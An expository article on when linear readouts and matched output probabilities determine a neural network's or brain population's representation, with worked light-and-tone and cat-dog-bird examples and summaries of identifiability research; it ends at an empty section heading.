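# When linearly decoded targets determine a neural representation

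## Readouts, representations and what it means to identify one

A neural representation is the pattern of activity that a set of inputs produces in a population of neurons or a layer of units in an artificial neural network. To find out what this activity represents, researchers often use linear decoding, which looks for a weighted sum of the activities that reproduces a quantity of interest, such as the category of an image or the position of an animal in a room. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain that a single downstream neuron could compute such a sum, so the information a linear decoder finds is "explicit" in the code and ready for use. They also warn that successful decoding leaves much about the representation undetermined, because many different patterns of activity can support the same readout. Identifiability theory deals with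 how many patterns can do so and which further facts would narrow them down to one. It comes from statistics and econometrics and was uncommon in deep learning before about 2016.

Let Z be the matrix of activities of m neurons over N inputs, with one row per neuron and one column per input. The targets form a matrix Y, also with one column per input, and r is the number of linearly independent targets. A linear readout is a matrix of weights W such that WZ = Y. An affine readout may also add a constant.

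Suppose an animal sees a light, hears a tone, gets both or neither, while an experimenter records the firing rates of two neurons in spikes per second. The target is the number of signals present.

| | Neither | Light | Tone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The weights W = (0.2, 0.2) give the correct value for both signals together, 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, and for the other columns. Here the weights happen to mirror what the neurons respond to, but weights do not in general. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a brain-imaging decoder with two measurement channels, one carrying signal plus noise and the other carrying only noise from the same source. The best decoder puts a large negative weight on the channel without signal, because subtracting it cancels the noise.

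### Conditions and a class of transformations

In classical statistics, a model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, point out that neural networks don't meet this definition, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not what the network computes. Neural networks therefore need a weaker definition.

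The weakened definition combines a set of conditions with a class of transformations. The conditions might be that some W satisfies WZ = Y, or that the network has reached the minimum of its training loss. The class might be all reorderings of the neurons. The representation is identifiable up to that class if any two representations that meet the conditions differ only by a member of the class. The class must be a group, meaning that it contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two in turn. Otherwise, calling two representations equivalent when a member of the class relates them would not sort representations into separate families. The appendix to *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that choosing the class means specifying exactly which ambiguities one accepts as unresolvable.

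Calling a representation "identifiable" therefore means very little unless the class is named, and authors use the word for different things. Roeder and colleagues count a representation as linearly identifiable if it is fixed up to any invertible linear map. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023), in *σ-PCA*, call a linear transformation identifiable only if no rotation remains free, which rules out most of the transformations that linear identifiability allows.

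Identifiability in this sense concerns which solutions the conditions permit, not whether a training run on limited data reaches one. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticize most existing theory for assuming infinite data and complete convergence. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, relax the definition by requiring two solutions to match only to within an error ε after the best transformation in the class.

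### The ladder

The possible outcomes can be roughly ordered by how much the conditions determine. In the weakest case, they determine only the target. In the table, raising neuron 1 and lowering neuron 2 by the same amount leaves the readout unchanged, and such directions make up the readout's null space. The light and the tone could then evoke the same activities, 1 and 4, and the two signals together could evoke 10 and 0. The readout would still give 0, 1, 1, 2, but no decoder of any kind could tell the light from the tone.

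One level up, the representation is fixed up to an invertible linear map. Z may become AZ for any invertible matrix A, and the readout WA⁻¹ then recovers the old targets. Suppose neuron 1 now fires at the sum of the two old rates while neuron 2 is unchanged. Neuron 1's rates are now 0, 5, 5, 10, and the weights (0.2, 0) suffice. Everything that was linearly decodable before still is, but the geometry has changed. The angle between the responses to light and tone has fallen from 90 to 45 degrees, and the distance between the response to the tone and the response to neither signal has grown from 5 to about 7.1. Neuron 2 now has a readout weight of zero, although it responds to the tone exactly as before.

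Such maps arise in layered networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks, where one can multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse without changing the output. Researchers disagree about whether to treat the hidden representations before and after this change as equivalent. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) describe both positions in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Raghu and colleagues argued for equivalence because a following linear layer can always undo the map. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is sensitive to such maps, and that when there are more neurons than inputs, this criterion makes all full-rank representations equivalent.

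Noise gives another reason for doubt. If we shrink neuron 2's responses to a thousandth of their size, the tone remains perfectly decodable without noise, using a weight a thousand times larger. With any realistic noise added after the shrinking, the tone can no longer be decoded.

If only rotations and reflections remain free, this problem disappears. These maps preserve all distances and angles between the responses to different inputs. As Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) note in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, they also leave unchanged the accuracy of a linear decoder that pays a penalty for large squared weights. What they do not preserve is the tuning of single neurons, that is, how each neuron's activity depends on the stimulus. Rotating the activities in the table by about 53 degrees gives:

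| | Neither | Light | Tone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | −4 | 3 | −1 |

The weights (0.28, −0.04) again produce 0, 1, 1, 2. But where each neuron responded to one signal, each now responds to both. In the terms used for recorded neurons, two modular neurons have become two mixed ones. (The negative entries are impossible as firing rates, which is why a requirement of nonnegative activity can rule rotations out.)

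Kanavati and colleagues consider rotation the worst ambiguity because it mixes the underlying quantities, and they consider changes of scale, sign and order trivial by comparison. The next step allows only these milder changes, permutation and rescaling. Each neuron's tuning curve keeps its shape, but its amplitude and the neuron's place in the list can change, and a negative scale factor turns the curve upside down. The top step allows only permutation. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) say that in this case all the best solutions contain the same set of neurons, "but shuffled".

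| What remains free | Linearly decodable information | Distances and angles | Single-neuron tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in unread directions | Only the target is sure to survive | Lost | Lost |
| Invertible linear map | Survives, if there is no noise | Lost | Lost |
| Rotation or reflection | Survives, at the same cost in weights | Survive | Lost |
| Permutation with rescaling | Survives, if there is no noise | Lost where scale factors differ | Shape survives, size does not |
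| Permutation alone | Survives | Survive | Survives, apart from the neurons' order |

Permutation with rescaling and rotation are separate freedoms, and neither is a special case of the other. For example, doubling only one neuron's activity stretches the geometry, which no rotation does. Both freedoms include permutation alone, and both are included in the invertible linear maps. Allowing them together permits every invertible linear map, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out, because any such map breaks down into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each feature and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection).

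Real networks can be placed roughly on the ladder. Nelson and colleagues took pairs of models with the same architecture and training data, found the best transformation of each type from one to the other, and measured the average remaining mismatch as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mismatch was 0.219 after the best permutation, 0.150 after the best rotation with an overall change of scale, and 0.131 after the best linear map. For two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18, the figures were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. Some decline was certain because each class of transformations includes the one before it. Still, in both pairs most of the improvement came with rotation, and allowing a general linear map added rather little.

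### The similarity matrix

The similarity matrix Q = ZᵀZ contains the dot product of the population's responses to each pair of inputs. In the example, the dot product is 25 for light with itself, 0 for light with tone, 25 for light with both signals, and 50 for both signals with themselves. Rotating the responses leaves Q unchanged, so the rotated table gives the same values. For light with tone, the calculation is 3 × 4 + (−4) × 3 = 0. Conversely, two populations of equal size with the same Q differ by at most a rotation or reflection, so Q determines Z up to that difference.

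Q also gives the distances between responses, since the squared distance between the responses to inputs i and j is Qᵢᵢ + Qⱼⱼ − 2Qᵢⱼ. Neuroscientists often use a matrix of distances instead of Q. The choice matters only if the whole population shifts by a constant, which changes the dot products but not the distances. Subtracting each neuron's mean first removes this difference.

Q is also directly related to readouts. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used score for comparing two networks, measures how well their similarity matrices match. Harvey and colleagues show that it equals the normalised average agreement between the networks' best linear readouts, fitted with a penalty on the weights, over targets that are uncorrelated across inputs.

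### Agreement between models and recovery of latent variables

A representation can be compared with the world as well as with another representation. Reizinger and colleagues imagine that a renderer produced each photograph in a collection from a list of variables: the type of object, its colour, its position and the lighting. These are the latent variables, or sources. A representation recovers them if some transformation in a specified class turns it into the true list. Here too some ambiguity may be harmless, as when one description gives colour as red, green and blue values and another as hue, saturation and brightness.

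The literature has two pairs of names for the distinction. Reizinger and colleagues call agreement between trained models relative identifiability and recovery of the truth absolute identifiability. Nelson and colleagues call the same two notions statistical and structural identifiability, and trace the structural notion to econometrics, in particular to a 1950 paper by Koopmans and Reiersøl. The two are easy to confuse because authors often use "identifiable" for both. Dorrell and colleagues treat both in one paper, with one result on recovering true sources from mixed data and another on whether all optimal populations contain the same neurons.

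Two networks can agree perfectly even when both recover the sources poorly. Suppose two laboratories train networks on the light-and-tone task and both end up with the rotated table. Their networks agree neuron for neuron, which is the top step of the ladder, but no neuron in either network stands for the light or the tone. Recovering the sources requires a linear map that we would have to know already.

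A worse problem arises when the model cannot express the true rule at all. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to data from a curve. Suppose the true rule is y = x², observed at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Least squares gives a unique solution, y = 3x − 1. The coefficients are identifiable in the statistical sense, but a different rule produced the data.

Conversely, if two models each recover the light and the tone up to order and scale, then reordering and rescaling turn one model into the other. Recovery is the stronger claim and requires assumptions about how the data arose. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), which concerns a family of generative models, first establishes recovery up to a linear map, then adds conditions that reduce the map to a permutation with a separate distortion of each variable. It also describes special cases, some with Gaussian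 latent variables, in which the linear mixing cannot be removed.

The distinction matters for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which is that networks trained in different ways converge on the same representation. Reizinger and colleagues observe that this hypothesis is about how learned representations resemble one another, whereas most identifiability results are about how a learned representation relates to an assumed truth. Evidence that networks converge therefore does not yet show that they have found the variables that generated the data.

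### Who needs which step

Neuroscience has long studied single neurons, as in Hubel and Wiesel's classic finding that many cells in the visual cortex of cats respond according to the orientation of an edge. More recent work on large populations often studies representational geometry instead, meaning the distances between responses. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains that the neurons' tuning curves determine this geometry but cannot be recovered from it. For example, the geometry can be the same whether a few selective neurons carry a distinction or many neurons share it. This is an advantage for some purposes. Nobody can match a monkey's neurons one by one with a human's or with the units of a model, but their geometries can still be compared because geometry ignores rotations.

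If the demands on a brain area determine its activity only up to rotation, any one neuron's tuning curve is partly accidental, and decades of recordings reveal less about function than they seem to. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defends studying single neurons on the ground that biological constraints can both limit the algorithms available to the brain and shape tuning, so that tuning can show which algorithm the brain uses. This defence holds only if the constraints are strong enough to determine the representation more precisely than up to rotation.

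Researchers in interpretability, who try to explain what trained networks compute from their internal activity, face the same choice. If two networks agree up to an invertible linear map, any target that a probe (a linear readout fitted by the investigator) can decode from one can also be decoded from the other, though the probe's weights need refitting. A label for an individual unit carries over only if the networks agree up to permutation, with or without rescaling. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) notes that if a later layer can undo any rotation of an earlier one, an individual neuron could represent any feature without the output changing.

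*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) frames this as two rival hypotheses. The arbitrary basis hypothesis is that networks trained from different starting weights share a geometry but have randomly rotated axes. The convergent basis hypothesis is that their individual units develop similar tuning. In experiments across several architectures and training sets, the axes aligned more closely than expected by chance. This counts against fully random rotation, but alignment above chance is much weaker than agreement up to permutation.

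## What linear decodability alone leaves free

Suppose we know only that some readout W satisfies WZ = Y. How much this constrains Z depends on the number of independent targets, r, relative to the number of neurons, m.

To see why, note that we can drop targets that are weighted sums of the others, one at a time, until Y has exactly r rows, because a readout that produces the remaining targets can also produce the dropped ones. W then has r rows and m columns. The rank of a product never exceeds the rank of either factor, and Y has rank r, so W must also have rank r. Since W has only m columns, r cannot be larger than m.

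If r = m, W is square and has full column rank, which means that it ignores no direction of activity. It therefore has an inverse, and Z = W⁻¹Y. Now take a second population Z′ whose readout W′ gives the same targets. Since W′Z′ = Y = WZ, we get Z′ = AZ with A = W′⁻¹W, and A is invertible because both factors are. Every such map is also allowed, because the readout can undo it, so the targets determine Z up to an invertible linear map and no further. (An affine readout also leaves the population free to shift by a constant, and r then counts the targets that remain independent after we subtract their means.)

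If r is smaller than m, W has a null space of m − r dimensions. We can add a different vector from this null space to the response to each input without changing WZ. Over N inputs, this leaves (m − r)N numbers undetermined, even when we hold W fixed. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, find the same undetermined term in trained classifiers, whose optimal representation is a linear part plus an arbitrary part that does not affect the readout's output.

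The light-and-tone example has two neurons, so when the number of signals is the only target, r = 1 and one direction is free. For the weights (0.2, 0.2), every solution has neuron 1 firing at 2.5y + t and neuron 2 at 2.5y − t, where y is the target and t is any number. In the original table t was 0, 2.5, −2.5 and 0, but t need not depend on the signals. It could follow the animal's running speed, and a second decoder could then recover running speed from the population even though the first readout doesn't use it. If firing rates must be nonnegative, t must lie between −2.5y and 2.5y, so it can still vary whenever a signal is present.

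Now make the presence of the light and the presence of the tone separate targets, so that r = 2. Here is another population that delivers both:

| | Neither | Light | Tone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: light | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target: tone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Subtracting neuron 2's rate from neuron 1's gives the light, and halving neuron 2's rate gives the tone. These weights give two equations for two unknown rates, so each column has only one solution and t no longer appears. Only the choice of weights remains free. Neuron 1's new rate is 0.2 times its old rate plus 0.4 times neuron 2's old rate, and neuron 2's new rate is 0.4 times its old rate.

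Only linearly independent targets count toward r. Adding the number of signals as a third target leaves r at 2, because that number is the sum of the other two targets. Adding "both signals present" would raise r to 3, and no linear readout of two neurons could produce all three targets exactly. Most networks have far fewer independent targets than neurons. For example, a layer of 1,024 units that feeds ten outputs has at least 1,014 independent directions that do not affect those outputs.

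### All the solutions of a two-layer linear network

The rank argument treats Z as a table we can fill in freely. In a network, earlier weights have to compute Z from the inputs, which might rule out many tables. Braun and colleagues worked out exactly which tables remain possible in the simplest network with a hidden layer. Its input weights F turn inputs X into hidden activities Z = FX, its readout W turns these into outputs, and both layers are linear. The network minimises the squared error, and its hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. It therefore computes the same outputs on the training data as ordinary linear regression. The analysis assumes nothing about the data or about how the network reached its weights.

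Let M be the smallest regression map, the one that ignores any input direction absent from the data. Its singular value decomposition, M = USVᵀ, gives r input directions (the columns of V), the output directions they map to (the columns of U) and the strength of each connection (the diagonal of S). When the regression fits all the targets exactly, r equals the number of independent targets. The decomposition splits the input space into relevant directions, which affect the targets, irrelevant directions, which vary in the data without affecting the targets, and unobserved directions, which never occur in the data.

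For example, the light-and-tone network could have a third input, an odour that never appears in training, with the number of signals again as the target. The odour direction is then unobserved, the relevant direction is light plus tone, and the irrelevant direction is light minus tone, since exchanging one signal for the other doesn't change the count.

In the notation used here, Braun and colleagues write every optimal solution as

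F = B√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

W = U√S B⁺ + Ψ + Γ₃(I − ZZ⁺)

where Pᵢ and Pᵤ pick out the irrelevant and unobserved parts of an input, and the superscript ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a matrix without one has.

The terms B√S Vᵀ and U√S B⁺ form the core, which performs the task. B can be any matrix with m rows and r independent columns, and it determines which hidden directions carry the relevant information. B⁺ undoes this mapping in the readout. For example, if B maps light plus tone to the activities (10, 10), the core readout is (0.1, 0.1), and the output for both signals together is 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

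Γ₁ maps irrelevant inputs into the hidden layer. If it maps light minus tone to (6, −2), then, since the two signals together produce (10, 10), the light alone produces (8, 4) and the tone alone produces (2, 6). The core readout now gives 1.2 for the light and 0.8 for the tone, instead of 1 for each, because (6, −2) has a component (2, 2) along the core. Adding Ψ = (−0.05, 0.05) corrects these errors. The full readout is then (0.05, 0.15), and the outputs are again 1 for the light, 1 for the tone and 2 for both together.

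Such a correction is possible only if every irrelevant direction that enters the core also extends outside it. If light minus tone had gone to (2, 2), the responses would have been (6, 6) and (4, 4), and no weights could assign both the value 1. Braun and colleagues require that at least as many irrelevant dimensions go outside the core as into it. This requirement is necessary but not sufficient. If one irrelevant direction went only into the core and another went only outside it, they would meet this requirement, but nothing could cancel the interference from the first.

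Γ₂ is unrestricted, because an odour that never occurs cannot cause a training error. Γ₃ is the readout from hidden directions that no training input activates. If a third neuron stayed silent throughout training, its readout weight could be anything.

With some of these solutions, the output would change a lot if the odour did appear. If the odour evoked (100, 0), for example, the output would jump by 5. Braun and colleagues therefore also consider the least-squares solutions, which make the overall map WF as small as possible and so equal to M. The odour must then have no effect on the output, though it may still drive the neurons. It could evoke (30, −10), for example, because 0.05 × 30 − 0.15 × 10 = 0. Responses to the training inputs are as free as before, since Γ₂ does not affect them.

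### An elephant in the hidden layer

For the training inputs, Z = B√S VᵀX + Γ₁PᵢX, so the similarity matrix Q = ZᵀZ depends on the choice of both B and Γ₁. B determines the similarities between the inputs' relevant parts, Γ₁ determines those between their irrelevant parts, and products of the two add similarities between relevant and irrelevant parts. In the version with responses (8, 4) and (2, 6), the light and the tone are 45 degrees apart instead of the original 90, although the network computes the same function.

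The similarity matrix is almost arbitrary when the inputs are linearly independent, as they usually are when there are fewer inputs than input dimensions. Any table Z can then be produced by some choice of input weights, so every table from which the targets are linearly decodable belongs to an optimal network.

Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with 16 items arranged in a hierarchy of living things and objects. The inputs were random vectors, and the 31 targets recorded which nodes of the hierarchy each item falls under, so that a pea counts as alive, a plant and a vegetable. They chose input weights that made the table of hidden activities, 16 units by 16 items, look like an elephant. They then fitted a readout and trained both layers by gradient descent until they reached an exact solution. The trained network produced the same outputs as any other optimal network, and its similarity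 matrix had plenty of structure that did not come from the hierarchy at all.

The elephant results from the choice of the matrix B alone, because there are no unread directions here. A binary tree over 16 items has 31 nodes, including one for each item alone, so the targets have rank 16, the same as the number of hidden units. By the rank argument, the elephant and any optimal representation that mirrors the hierarchy differ by an invertible linear map. The elephant thus illustrates Kornblith and colleagues' objection to treating representations as equivalent whenever such a map relates them.

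Conversely, two networks with identical hidden activities can compute different functions, because changing the readout alone changes the output.

### Networks with a nonlinearity

No comparable list of all solutions exists for nonlinear networks, even those with one hidden layer. Braun and colleagues instead modified a trained network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units, which output zero when their summed input is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The network had learned to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, starting from small random weights, and its hidden activities had become grouped by digit. The researchers then optimised the weights so that the hidden activities evoked by 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while constraining the predicted digit to stay the same for every image in the training set.

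This constraint is looser than WZ = Y. The ten output scores could move as long as the highest one remained the highest, so the experiment demonstrates freedom at a fixed classification and leaves open how much there is at a fixed output. For that, Braun and colleagues used changes that preserve the output exactly:

- reordering the units together with their connections;
- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, which works for ReLU units because their output scales with their input;
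- duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies;
- adding a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones;
- changing the input weights along directions that never occur in the data, which preserves the output on the data though not everywhere.

Reordering units does not change Q, and neither do changes along unobserved directions, as long as we compute Q from the training inputs. The other three changes do alter it. Each unit contributes the products of its responses to every pair of inputs, and Q is the sum of these contributions. Duplicating a unit doubles its contribution, tripling its activity multiplies the contribution by nine, and an unread unit adds a new pattern. Using only exact changes, Braun and colleagues again obtained a similarity matrix that did not reflect the task.

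Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that a broad family of function-preserving changes to networks with one hidden layer affects the hidden activities only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. They then asked how closely Q could match a reference similarity matrix, such as one from brain recordings, while the function stayed fixed, measuring the match by the correlation between off-diagonal entries. For ReLU units, the range of attainable correlations widens with the number of hidden units until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. If no input is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), correlations arbitrarily close to 1 and to −1 are both attainable, whatever the reference. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum suffice,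 which is 4,949 units for 100 images.

Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks fell into two families with nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. Theiss and colleagues then took a unit from the first family, added it to a network from the second without connecting it to the output, duplicated it and scaled up both copies. The enlarged network's similarity matrix resembled those of the first family, although the network still computed the same function.

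These networks have less freedom than linear ones in one respect. In a linear network, any invertible map can mix the hidden units, so no unit's tuning need survive. The changes that Theiss and colleagues studied can hide the features a function depends on among other features, but cannot remove them. With a tanh nonlinearity, every feature of the smallest equivalent network persists up to a scale factor. With ReLU, at least one of two mirror-image versions of each feature persists. Under these changes, some single-unit tuning is therefore preserved even though the geometry need not be. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their family contains every function-preserving change, and networks that agree only on a finite set of inputs may differ in further ways.

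### Generalisation and input noise

In two-layer linear networks, requiring the network to do well on new data or tolerate noisy inputs does not force its hidden representation to reflect the task. Both requirements concern only the overall map WF. Inserting an invertible map between the layers and undoing it in the readout can change the hidden representation, but it leaves WF, and therefore the outputs, unchanged.

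To study generalisation, Braun and colleagues searched among the optimal solutions for those with the smallest error on a second dataset. The training data already determine the map on relevant and irrelevant directions, so the solutions' maps can differ only on unobserved ones. Suppose the new data contain the odour, which counts as one more signal. A response of (20, 0) to the odour gives the right output, since 0.05 × 20 = 1, and leaves the responses to light and tone unchanged. Good performance on the second dataset is therefore not evidence about the representation of the first.

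For input noise they derived a formula. If independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² disturbs every input, the expected loss rises by σ²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of WF. A network that ignores the odour has the map (1, 1, 0) and pays σ². One whose output jumps by 5 has the map (1, 1, 5) and pays 13.5σ². Robustness therefore selects the least-squares solutions, but these have the same freedom in their responses to the training inputs as all the others. The network with responses (5, 0) and (0, 5) and the network with (8, 4) and (2, 6) are equally robust. (Noise in the weights is another matter, because it does favour particular geometries.)

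Experiments with nonlinear networks gave consistent results. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST from eight random starting points, then made altered versions by rescaling units, duplicating units, adding units whose output was not used, or perturbing weights along unobserved input directions. Only perturbing the weights made the networks more sensitive to input noise, and when there was almost no noise, none of the alterations raised the test error.

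Theiss and colleagues argue that training on broader, harder tasks need not reduce the number of solutions and make networks converge if the networks grow along with their tasks, as they tend to in practice. The same holds in the rank argument, where extra targets raise r but reduce the number of unread directions, m − r, only if m grows by less than r does.

### Trained networks are not random draws

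The theorems describe every possible solution, but ordinary training may reach only a small, orderly subset of them, which would explain why patterns such as the elephant aren't found in networks trained that way. Braun and colleagues accept this point. Their own MNIST network had a task-like geometry until they deliberately reshaped it, and they note that gradient descent is thought to prefer certain solutions even when the training objective doesn't specify them. Similarly, Dorrell and colleagues point out that if a network is penalized for its activity, units disconnected from the output will be nearly inactive and so will hardly affect the similarity matrix.

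*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves that stochastic gradient descent leads to matching geometries in one setting, deep linear networks placed between frozen invertible matrices. The networks may differ in width and depth and may receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs. Most solutions that minimise the loss do not have matching geometries, because invertible maps between the layers are free here too. But stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights in finite steps on random batches of data, behaves approximately as if it added a penalty on the average squared size of the gradient. For each layer, this penalty depends on the product of the size of the incoming activity and the size of the gradient at the layer's output. Inserting an invertible matrix that shrinks the activities enlarges the gradients, so the penalty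 is smallest at some balance between the two. Ziyin and Chuang show that this balance is unique up to rotation, so every layer of every such network has the same similarity matrix, apart from an overall scale.

This strong conclusion depends on the details of training. The proof identifies the minimisers of the penalised loss but doesn't show that training reaches them, and it requires the remaining errors to be independent of the inputs. Ziyin and Chuang also list changes that make the result fail. Training in infinitely small steps preserves traces of the initial weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, selects a geometry that depends on how the inputs were transformed. Multiplying the targets by an invertible matrix also changes the geometry, even though the same quantities remain linearly decodable. So where these networks' representations agree, the agreement comes from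 the training procedure and has little to do with decodability. Ziyin and Chuang add that alignment in real models has been around 0.2, where 1 is perfect.

Evidence from ordinary training is mixed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons of independently trained networks found shared structure, but also substantial variation across training conditions and similarity measures. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) examined thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks and found that networks that perform equally well on the same task can differ greatly internally.

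*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) tests the preference directly. The researchers trained recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself over time, on standard neuroscience tasks. They then trained new networks with one added loss term, which penalized activity that a linear map could predict from the earlier networks. The new networks still solved the tasks, but with solutions that ordinary training had not produced. These had a different geometry and encoded the task variables more nonlinearly. They also did not use fixed points, the stable states of activity in which the usual solutions hold information.

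## Matching a full output distribution fixes the representation up to a linear map

The digit network that Braun and colleagues reshaped into elephants only had to keep predicting the same digit for each image. Classifiers normally give a probability for every label, and a language model gives one for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If two networks agree on all these probabilities, their representations can differ much less. With enough labels, an invertible linear map turns one network's last hidden layer into the other's.

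In such a network, an input x evokes activities z(x), which form one column of Z. Each label k has its own vector of readout weights, wₖ, which forms one row of W. The label's score is the dot product wₖ · z(x). The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which makes them positive and lets them add up to 1:

p(k | x) = exp(wₖ · z(x)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z(x))

### From equal probabilities to a linear map

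Suppose a second network, with activities z′(x) and label vectors w′ₖ, has as many neurons as the first and gives the same probabilities for every input. Choose one label as a reference, call it label 0, and divide the probability of label k by that of label 0. The sum in the denominator is the same for both labels, so it cancels. Taking the logarithm leaves the log-odds:

log [p(k | x) / p(0 | x)] = (wₖ − w₀) · z(x)

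So although the probabilities are not linear in the activities, the log-odds are. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, and therefore

(wₖ − w₀) · z(x) = (w′ₖ − w′₀) · z′(x)

for every input and every label. Each label other than the reference gives one such equation, and with m neurons we need m of them. If we stack m differences as the rows of square matrices D and D′, the equations become D z(x) = D′ z′(x). If D′ has an inverse, then

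z′(x) = D′⁻¹D z(x)

D and D′ contain only label vectors, so the matrix D′⁻¹D is the same for every input, and it is invertible if D is. This is the same argument we used to determine Z when r = m, except that the targets are now log-odds. The readout can undo any invertible linear map of the representation, so the probabilities can determine the representation only up to such a map.

For example, suppose two networks with two neurons each classify photographs as cat, dog or bird. In the first, the label vectors are (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (0, 0) for bird, so its activities are the log-odds of cat against bird and of dog against bird. In the second, the label vectors are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 0).

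| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cat | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Probability of dog | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Probability of bird | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| First network's activities | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Second network's activities | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) |

For photo 1, the second network's score for cat is 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2 and its score for dog is 1, both the same as in the first network. The map from the first network to the second adds neuron 2's activity to neuron 1's. We can work out this map from the first two photos alone, and it then determines the second network's response to photo 3. If that response were (−2, 0) instead, the second network would give dog and bird a probability of 0.47 each, and the two networks' probabilities would no longer match.

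An invertible linear map can still change distances and tuning. Photos 1 and 3 are 3.6 units apart in the first network and 5.4 in the second. Neuron 1 gives the log-odds of cat in one network and the sum of both log-odds in the other.

Roeder and colleagues proved the theorem in this form. Their proof builds on nonlinear independent component analysis, the study of when latent variables can be recovered from nonlinear mixtures of them. In 2018, Hyvärinen and colleagues showed that a certain binary classifier recovers such variables up to a linear map plus a constant, but they had to assume that latent variables generated the data through an invertible function. Roeder and colleagues compared two trained models directly, without latent variables, so their theorem needs no assumption about how the inputs arise.

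Roeder and colleagues state the theorem for the label vectors themselves, which is slightly too strong, because the probabilities determine only the differences between label vectors. Adding the same vector, say (5, 5), to all three label vectors of a network changes the three scores for any photo by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem for these differences. The correction doesn't affect the result for the activities. If each label also has its own constant, as in most classifiers, the constants enter the equations for the log-odds and the map between the two representations becomes affine.

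### The diversity condition

The proof requires D and D′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Forming m differences takes m + 1 labels, so three labels are enough for two neurons but not for three neurons. The differences must also be linearly independent. If the label vectors for bird, cat and dog were (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), every difference would be a multiple of (1, 1), and the network could change its activities along (1, −1) without changing any probability.

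Nielsen and colleagues require only one of the two models to be diverse, but both its representations and its label vectors must vary in every direction. The other model's label vectors must then be diverse too, because the two models have the same table of log-odds. The first model's table, DZ, has rank m, so the second model's table, D′Z′, can match it only if D′ also has rank m.

Language models have more than enough labels. GPT-2, released in 2019, chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has a 768-dimensional representation. Among image classifiers, the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, are enough for a vision transformer with 768 dimensions but not for ResNet-50, which has 2,048. The classes can determine at most 999 of ResNet-50's dimensions, leaving at least 1,049 free.

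Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild when there are enough labels, because networks start from random weights and, with randomly drawn vectors, the differences are almost never linearly dependent. This argument holds for the starting weights, but training can pull label vectors towards a common subspace. Even if they only come close to it, D′ becomes nearly singular, and its inverse greatly magnifies any small disagreement between the two sets of log-odds.

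*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows what the probabilities still determine when the condition fails. Suppose a network has three neurons, its activity is always zero along the third axis, and its label vectors differ only along the first and third. The probabilities then depend only on activity along the first axis, because the labels don't differ along the second and there is no activity along the third. The paper calls the number of directions that affect the output the model's effective complexity, which is one in this example. It proves that two models with the same probabilities have the same effective complexity, and that an invertible linear map relates the parts of their representations that lie in these directions, while the remaining parts are unconstrained. Unlike the original theorem, this one also covers two models of different widths.

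### Experiments with trained networks

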